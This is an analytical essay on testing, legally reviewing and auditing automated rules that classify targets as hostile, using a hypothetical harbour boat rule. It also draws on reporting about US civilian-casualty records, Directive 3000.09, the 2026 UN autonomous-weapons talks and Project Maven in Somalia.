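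The last test matters most. A crew that answers after 61 seconds has cooperated, but if the program decides only once, at 60 seconds, the boat may stay classified as hostile until somebody changes the label by hand. The twelve-row table couldn't show this because it contains no times.

Auditors also need to test the rule over several minutes on boats near a limit. Suppose a boat is doing 19 knots, and each radar reading has a 5% chance of showing 20 or more. If one such reading is enough to label the boat as fast and the label then sticks, the chance that the boat gets the label at some point in 60 readings is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This assumes independent errors. Tracking software usually smooths its readings, which would lower the figure. Requiring several high readings in a row would also lower it, but would delay warnings about real attackers.

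### Changing one irrelevant feature

In another kind of test, the tester changes something about a track that shouldn't affect its label and checks whether the label stays the same. Software engineers call the general approach metamorphic testing. It is useful because the tester doesn't need to know the correct label, which is often the hardest thing to determine about a boat.

The harbour rule ignores a boat's name, so changing the name should not affect the boat's classification, but changing only the time of day might. If the software starts a new log of replies at midnight, a crew that answered at 23:58 is on record as cooperative at 23:59 and has no reply on record at 00:01. The rule then classifies the boat as hostile, although nothing about the boat has changed.

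These tests can reveal more about learned classifiers and language models, because nobody wrote down what those models depend on. A tester could give a language model 1,000 pairs of tracks that differ only in the boat's name, with an English name in one and an Arabic name in the other. If 30 pairs get different labels, at least 30 of the 2,000 labels must be wrong, though the tester can't tell which. The test won't catch a model that gives both boats in a pair the same wrong label.

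For rules about people, a tester could change a person's recorded sex and nothing else. That would expose a profile that uses sex directly, a practice Maya Brehm objected to, but not a profile that infers sex from travel or telephone habits, because those would stay the same.

Some changes, such as a boat slowing down, turning away or answering, can count against a hostile classification but should not cause one. A tester can apply such changes to thousands of recorded tracks and examine every case where the classification switches to hostile. Sometimes there will be a good reason for the switch, as when a boat slows beside a tanker and may be laying a charge. Someone who knows the harbour therefore has to judge which changes are irrelevant or reassuring.

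### Trials on things the rule should not capture

To show that a rule works, a developer will naturally test it on attackers, but as with Moyes's heat-seeking weapon, such a test can't reveal what else will set the rule off. The harbour rule needs trials on late ferries, pilot boats, jet skis, friendly patrol boats with broken IFF and the rescue launch with its busy crew.

A rule that marks no harmless boats as hostile in a trial may still do so in use. If it wrongly marks a share r of harmless boats, the chance that it marks none of n such boats in a trial is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit on r at the value where this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/n.

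| Harmless boats tried, none marked | Error rate could still be as high as | False alarms in 9,990 harmless passages |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 950 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

The calculation works only if the trial boats resemble the harbour's real traffic. Thirty difficult cases picked by an expert are an excellent way to learn what kinds of boat the rule captures, but they can't be used to estimate its error rate. Three hundred ordinary passages in July give an error rate that applies only to that month. Most of the harbour's false alarms come in storms, so the trial has to include storms.

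The navy can test the rule on real traffic by running it silently for a season. The software labels boats, but officers don't see the labels, and staff check each marked boat after it ties up. Over a full year, they would find about 50 fishing boats and other harmless vessels without anyone aiming at them. They would learn much less about missed attacks, since there are only 10 a year and hardly any can be checked at the quay. To study those, the navy needs crews who play attackers and are free to change their methods, including by approaching at 19 knots.

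### Errors that logic cannot find

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a program against its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether the requirements and the program suit the real task. The table and the solver are mainly verification tools. They can show that the repaired harbour rule never marks a boat as hostile if it hasn't been queried, but not that this is the right protection. The rule can pass verification and still classify the fishing boat with a dead radio as hostile.

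A proof about a rule doesn't show whether the data are true. The software might set "asked" to true when the operator presses the call button, even if the transmitter is dead. The proof then covers boats for which nobody pressed the button, rather than boats that received no call, as intended. The sailors on the *Gettysburg* made much the same mistake when they assumed that their IFF was working. To find a fault like this, somebody has to unplug the transmitter and see what appears on the screen.

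Writing the requirements down is useful because people can argue about them before the system is in use. A fisherman or a lifeboat coxswain who couldn't read the formula could still tell its author that crews in heavy weather don't answer the radio.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own reviews and need not publish them, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure.

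The Protocol doesn't define "means or method", so lawyers disagree about whether the phrase covers decision-support software. On a narrow reading, a program that displays a label is excluded because it does no damage, and requiring a weapons review for it would mean requiring one for maps too. On a broader reading, software that helps determine who is attacked is part of the method of attack. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued for reviewing such systems.

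The broader reading fits the purpose of the article better. Under the narrower reading, a state could avoid reviewing an automatic gun's target profile by moving the profile to a separate screen and giving an officer five seconds to press "confirm". The objection about maps shows that the broader reading needs a limit. A sensible one would be to require review only when the rules of engagement treat the software's output as a ground for using force.

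Even a state that accepts this may review the wrong thing, because some platforms let users write their own triggers. A lawyer might approve the platform in March, when it contains no rules, and an officer might write the harbour rule in June. The review would have covered the program that applies the rule, but nobody would have examined the rule itself. Changing 20 knots to 5 is even less likely to look like a new method of warfare, though it would classify nearly every moving boat as "fast".

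### Directive 3000.09

The United States isn't a party to the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own policies. The most important for automated targeting is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and a legal review when the department buys or modifies such a weapon.

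Under one directive, three senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Before development, they must verify that the weapon's design and planned use, including its logic for selecting targets, take account of risks to "non-targets". This is close to checking what else the targeting rule would match. Before use, they must check that somebody will monitor changes in the environment and the input data. The directive sets no maximum error rate and leaves thresholds for risk and reliability to an under secretary. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases.

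The same harbour rule gets very different treatment depending on what it is connected to.

| How the navy uses the rule | Probable status | Directive's testing rules | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| It puts labels on a screen with no link to a weapon | Not a weapon system | Don't apply | No |
| It is part of a gun's controls, and an officer selects each boat | Semi-autonomous weapon | Apply | No |
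| The gun selects and fires at matching boats by itself | Autonomous weapon | Apply | Yes, unless exempt |

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it probably doesn't cover most stand-alone decision-support software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes those that identify, point out and rank possible targets, provided an operator selects what to attack. One exemption from senior review covers autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if the weapons select and fire at materiel targets (equipment, as opposed to people) and an operator can intervene. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit this exemption, although a Patriot battery killed the Tornado's crew while defending itself against a supposed missile.

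Officials say little about how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

The January 2023 version was still the latest as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, though the department may have issued one without releasing it.

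Commentators differ on what the update should change. CSIS, a Washington think tank, discusses treating the whole sequence from detection to attack as a weapon system, which it says would require a new definition. Such a change could bring the harbour rule's screen within the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes keeping the present structure but tightening its terms, because people routinely confuse the existing categories.

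The presidential memorandum also ordered that standard methods for testing AI across national security agencies be established within 120 days. These methods might apply to decision-support software that the directive leaves out, but agencies can keep the methods classified. The memorandum's main aim is faster adoption of AI, and it directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deployment.

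A memorandum on counter-drone systems that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September also aims for speed. It calls for legal reviews of such weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will avoid extensive review. The memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable when drones are already attacking a base. Ten days would be plenty for the twelve-row table, a solver and the boundary tests. But a trial on 3,000 boats takes nearly four months at 27 harmless passages a day, so it would have to be finished before the 10 days begin.

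Under the memorandum, approvers must reuse another service's test results for the same threat. This saves time on equipment tests, but a false-alarm rate measured at a desert airfield may not hold at a fishing port, because the harmless traffic may differ even if the threat is the same.

A force can also change how it uses a label without editing the rule. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. If a gun that now waits for an officer to select each boat instead fired unless the officer objected, it would move to the last row of the table. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

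According to The Cove, American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and British policy requires "appropriate human oversight". An auditor can't test software against either phrase until someone decides what is appropriate for a particular harbour, for instance that an officer must look at a camera image before firing.

### The 2026 treaty talks

States have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's group of government experts adopted a final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The report set out elements for a possible agreement. Before the review conference that November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat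 Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged governments to use these elements to negotiate a binding protocol within a year.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker outcome. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

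About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

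The ICRC wants the eventual agreement to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. If states accepted that, they would need a way to decide whether a weapon is predictable, and trials on unintended objects would be an obvious option. The agreement would probably not cover the harbour rule as long as an officer decides whether to fire, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

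## Auditing a rule by its results

Even after thorough checks and trials, a navy has to find out what happens once officers act on the harbour rule's labels, because traffic changes, attackers adapt, and somebody may have edited the rule since the trial. An audit after use compares the labels with what the boats turned out to be. It depends on records that staff made at the time and on an independent finding of what each boat was.

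### What an auditor needs

If a patrol fires on a boat at night and the boat turns out to belong to two fishermen, an investigator needs five records.

| Record | In this case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the rule | The June version, in which "fast" meant 15 knots | She tests the current version, with its limit of 20, and wrongly blames the software |
| Inputs, as the software had them | 17 knots, inbound, queried twice, no reply | She can't tell a silent crew from a crew that nobody called |
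| Label | "Hostile", at 02:14 | She can't tell whether the officer acted on the label or on something else |
| Reviewer's decision | Accepted after nine seconds, camera image not opened | She can't separate a bad rule from a bad review |
| Independent finding | Nets aboard, no weapons, a blown fuse in the radio | She has nothing to compare the label with |

She can then look for the fault in four steps:

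1. Run the June version on the recorded inputs. If the result isn't "hostile", the program misapplied the rule.
2. Compare the inputs with the facts. If the boat was really doing 11 knots, the data were wrong.
3. Run the rule on the true facts. If it still labels the boat hostile, the rule itself is at fault.
4. Check what the officer could have seen. A camera image that showed nets would have been a reason to hold fire.

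Here the program and the data were fine, but the rule and the review both failed.

The US military's files on civilian casualties lack much of this. Khan (2021) analysed 1,311 military assessments of reported civilian harm in Iraq and Syria for *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, a New York Times investigation. The forms had no boxes for the specific factors behind a fatal error, and the few fields for causes or lessons were mostly empty or redacted. Strike logs were often incomplete or inaccurate. Investigators visited the strike site in only one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. A military spokesman replied that investigators might be unable to reach a site in hostile territory.

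A 2019 case shows why the label and the decision need separate records. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes an American raid near the Syrian village of Barisha. Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but this account doesn't show who judged it hostile, or why.

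Auditors also need to compare many cases. Larry Lewis, a researcher who has advised the Pentagon, studied how American forces dealt with civilian casualties in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2009. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* relates that the military investigated each incident, changed its guidance and promised to prevent a repeat, but similar incidents kept happening. One misclassified fishing boat with a dead radio looks like bad luck, but 40 in a year, all in storms, suggest that the rule is causing the errors.

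### What a sample of strikes leaves out

An audit that starts from strikes can reveal false positives but can't measure false negatives, because officers acting on the rule don't fire on boats it left unmarked. In two hypothetical harbours, patrols stop every marked boat and learn who was aboard.

| | First harbour | Second harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers among the marked boats | 9 of 59 | 9 of 59 |
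| Attackers among the unmarked boats | 1 | 91 |
| Share of attackers that the rule caught | 90% | 9% |

An auditor who examines only the marked boats will give both rules the same grade. To tell the rules apart, she has to examine unmarked boats as well. When attackers are rare, a small random sample will probably miss them. In the first harbour, a random sample of 300 of the 9,941 unmarked boats would have only a 3% chance of including the one attacker.

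She could instead concentrate on boats that nearly met the rule, such as those travelling at 15 to 20 knots. If she checks half of these and one in 100 of the others, each attacker she finds in the first group counts as 2 in her estimate, and each in the second as 100. Every successful attack by an unmarked boat is also a known miss, but that count would leave out attackers who looked around and went home.

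Auditing only the boats officers fired on would hide false positives too. Only 15% of the boats the rule flagged as hostile were attackers. When officers also had a camera that worked in all weather, attackers made up about 45% of the boats they still considered hostile, so an auditor who saw only those boats would overestimate the rule's precision by a factor of about three.

Official reviews of airstrikes often start from complaints, which have to reach the military and match a strike in its records. According to Khan, when reviewers found a case "noncredible", more than half the time it was because they could find no matching strike, or because too many strikes matched and the complaint had too little detail. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that reviewers dropped a claim of about 30 deaths in the Mosul neighbourhood of Siha because they couldn't find a place with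 that name.

Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. The Week's *US-led coalition has killed Iraqi civilians at rate 31 times higher* reports that they found one strike in five had killed a civilian, while the coalition's figures came to one civilian death for every 157 strikes. The sites were in areas that Islamic State (ISIS) had recently lost, so the rate may not hold for all 14,000 strikes in Iraq. Even so, the choice of area alone does not easily explain a 31-fold difference.

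### Counting the dead by the same rule

An audit becomes circular when the auditor uses the rule to decide which of the dead were hostile. Suppose a rule classifies every adult man in a certain valley as hostile, and a strike there kills 14 adult men, 5 of them fighters. The rule was right about 5 of the 14, or 36%. An auditor who also counts every adult man in the valley as hostile would record the rule as right about all 14, even if none of them had been a fighter.

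The Obama administration's reported practice of counting military-age men in a strike zone as combatants worked roughly this way. According to a May 2012 New York Times report, explicit intelligence could clear a man after his death, and the practice might partly explain the very low official counts of civilian deaths.

Besides the "simple logic" that military-age men near a target were probably up to no good, one official argued that al-Qaeda was too secretive to let innocent neighbours ride along with its weapons. In July 2016, the office of the Director of National Intelligence said it did not deem all such men combatants. It estimated that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants, but it gave no figures for individual strikes, so outsiders couldn't check how it had classified anyone.

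The 2016 statement answers the charge if it describes what analysts did throughout those years, but the "simple logic" argument does not, even if its premise is true. If 70% of the men in strike zones are fighters, each one is probably a fighter, but about 30 of every 100 men killed will not be. Classifying each man by what he probably was would count all 100 as fighters. Later evidence can correct the count only where someone looks for that evidence, and the United States had few people who could safely ask questions in a Pakistani valley.

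A review is also circular if it relies on the judgement that led to the strike. On 6 January 2017, an American strike in Mosul hit what planners believed was an ISIS headquarters for foreign fighters. Khan found that the strike killed 16 civilians in three homes. The military judged the allegation noncredible in its review, citing the pre-strike assessment that no civilians were in the building and 82 seconds of footage that showed no civilian casualties. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of follow-up by the newspaper.

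Changing the reason for a strike afterwards can have the same effect. In November 2016, a task force bombed a supposed explosives factory in Syria. The military's review concluded that it was more likely a cotton gin, but the task force still called it a legitimate target, citing a news report that ISIS controlled three-quarters of Syria's cotton. Whether a cotton gin that funds an enemy is a lawful target is a separate legal question. An audit would assess the original label, "explosives factory", and count it as wrong.

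Turse (2026) reports in *Total Whitewash* that the Pentagon's unreleased review of its 2025 attacks counted no civilians among those killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Intercept, which published the article, counts more than 120 civilian deaths in those strikes that year. The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists" without giving evidence. The reviewers' reasoning isn't public, but if they accepted that label for everyone aboard, the count of zero followed from the label and can't be used to check whether the label was correct. The same review counted 153 civilians killed in Yemen, so it didn't classify everyone American forces killed as hostile.

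Auditors can avoid this circular reasoning by counting people of unknown status separately. Suppose they establish that 3 of the 14 men were fighters and 4 were civilians, but can't determine the status of the other 7. Then between 3 and 10 of the 14 were fighters, or 21% to 71%. Only more evidence about those 7 would justify a narrower range.

### Three estimates of misidentification

Misidentification, or mistaking a civilian for an enemy, is the cause of civilian harm most similar to a false positive. Estimates of how often it causes such harm vary greatly.

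| Source | What it counted | Share involving misidentification |
|---|---|---|
| CNA | Civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan | About half |
| Pentagon files that Khan analysed | Airstrike cases in Iraq and Syria that the military judged credible | 4% |
| Khan's visits to strike sites | Incidents on the ground | 17% |

The first estimate comes from CNA (2018), the American research organisation where Lewis worked. In two of its examples, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. Lawfare attributes a similar figure to experts who had studied more than 2,000 incidents, but describes it as half of all incidents in Afghanistan rather than half of all casualties.

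A cause's share of incidents can differ greatly from its share of casualties. In the Pentagon's files, more than half of the credible cases involved someone entering the target area after the weapon was on its way, but these cases produced only 10% of the acknowledged casualties. Misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents at sites Khan visited but accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries there.

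Khan's 1,311 assessments were among at least 2,866 covering September 2014 to January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 credible, meaning the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties, so the 4% represents about nine cases. Khan visited the sites of 60 credible incidents and found the exact impact area and survivors or witnesses at 35. If the 17% refers to those 35, it represents six incidents. Allowing only for chance, the underlying rate could then be anywhere from about 8% to 33%.

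Differences between the wars explain part of the gap between CNA's figure and the others. In Afghanistan, American soldiers on the ground often faced people they might mistake for fighters, and they could investigate afterwards. Nick Schifrin, interviewing Lewis for PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, recalled that troops there would cordon off the scene of an incident. In Iraq and Syria, reviewers mostly had aerial video, which can't show who was inside a building.

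Video also reveals some mistakes better than others. A man who walks into the frame just before the explosion is easy to see, but a family whose house planners took for a headquarters may never appear at all. Suppose that 100 strikes harm civilians, half through misidentification and half because bystanders were too close. If reviewers detect 40 of the bystander cases but only 2 of the misidentifications, misidentification will account for 2 of the 42 cases in their files, or about 5% instead of half. Lewis and a colleague warned of such an undercount in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For more than three years, for example, the military did not record the Mosul homes as a case of civilian harm.

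Khan's visits avoided some of this problem, but most were to places where the military had already admitted harm. The 4% figure is probably much too low, but there isn't enough evidence to say whether the true share in Iraq and Syria was closer to 17% or to half.

These figures break down harmful incidents or casualties by cause and leave out strikes that harmed no civilians, so none of them is an error rate for a targeting rule. Misidentification could account for half of all civilian casualties whether forces mistook civilians for fighters in one strike in 10 or one in 1,000.

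### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of American strikes in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. It compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which include both alleged strikes and those the United States has acknowledged.

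| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but part of that increase reflects the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

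The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes) to one in five (at least 31 of the 153 later ones), but this rise may be due to chance. If strikes were independent and the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap of about this size roughly a quarter of the time.

Shabibi also names policy changes that could have raised the toll without Maven. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes, and the looser rules could also have made each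 strike more dangerous to civilians.

The counts also depend on who was looking. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars had identified 61 events of alleged civilian harm in Somalia since 2007. For 31 of these, either the US military had confirmed the harm or Airwars had rated the reports "fair", a grade that requires at least two credible sources. Amnesty International published an investigation of American strikes in Somalia in March 2019, so closer attention may have uncovered more deaths in the later period. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, Africa Command began acknowledging reports of civilian casualties only hours before that investigation appeared, in a press release.

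These figures support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but they don't show that it increased harm. Maven could have increased harm by helping crews find more targets, which was one of its purposes, but looser rules would also have given crews more targets to attack. Palantir, which took over from Google as a Maven contractor, told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to protecting civilians, but no figures support that claim.

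If the Pentagon disclosed which strikes used Maven, researchers could run a better test by comparing strikes with and without it in the same months and under the same rules. They would still have to check whether commanders used the software for harder targets. The results would apply mainly to the early software. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, its first models sometimes correctly detected fewer than 10% of objects in unfamiliar terrain. Nobody has shown that the rate was this low in Somalia, where the developers had obtained their first training footage.

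### Who can see the records

Outsiders can request records under the US Freedom of Information Act, but the process is slow. The New York Times made its first request in March 2017 and had to sue the Defense Department and Central Command. By December 2021 it had received fewer than half of the known assessments for Iraq and Syria, some of them heavily redacted, and it was suing again for the Afghan files. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon investigation of a 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. It was the first such investigation of a drone strike in Africa to become public.

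These files concern strikes and their victims, but an audit of a hostility rule would also need the rule's version history and the software's inputs. The military treats even the number of Maven-assisted strikes as classified. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* describes a rare exception to this secrecy in early 2024, when a Central Command official told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets of one night's strikes.

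Members of Congress receive an annual report on civilian casualties. They got the latest one in August 2026, when the Pentagon had not yet released it. Congress can also require outside research. It required *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment by McNerney, Tarini and colleagues in which Lewis took part. But access doesn't guarantee publication. Lewis told Khan that almost all his findings from the military's casualty files were cut from the 2018 Joint Chiefs study.

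Survivors usually have the least access to the evidence about a strike. U.S. Africa Command reviewed reports that strikes near the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025 had killed 10 to 12 civilians, and found too little evidence to link the deaths to its attacks. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, the command didn't say whether anyone had interviewed witnesses. The command could be right, since there was also ground fighting nearby, but residents can't see the evidence it used.

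The Pentagon had begun to build a staff for this work. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm led to new policies and about 166 hires, according to Lawfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut the workforce of the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and left Central Command's civilian-harm team with one person, Air Force Times reports, citing Politico.

In the month after those cuts, the deputy defense secretary made Maven an official programme for use across the armed forces. The military can therefore identify targets faster, but it has far fewer people to examine the results. One assessor spending a working day on each target would need about four years to review the more than 1,000 targets that American forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran.
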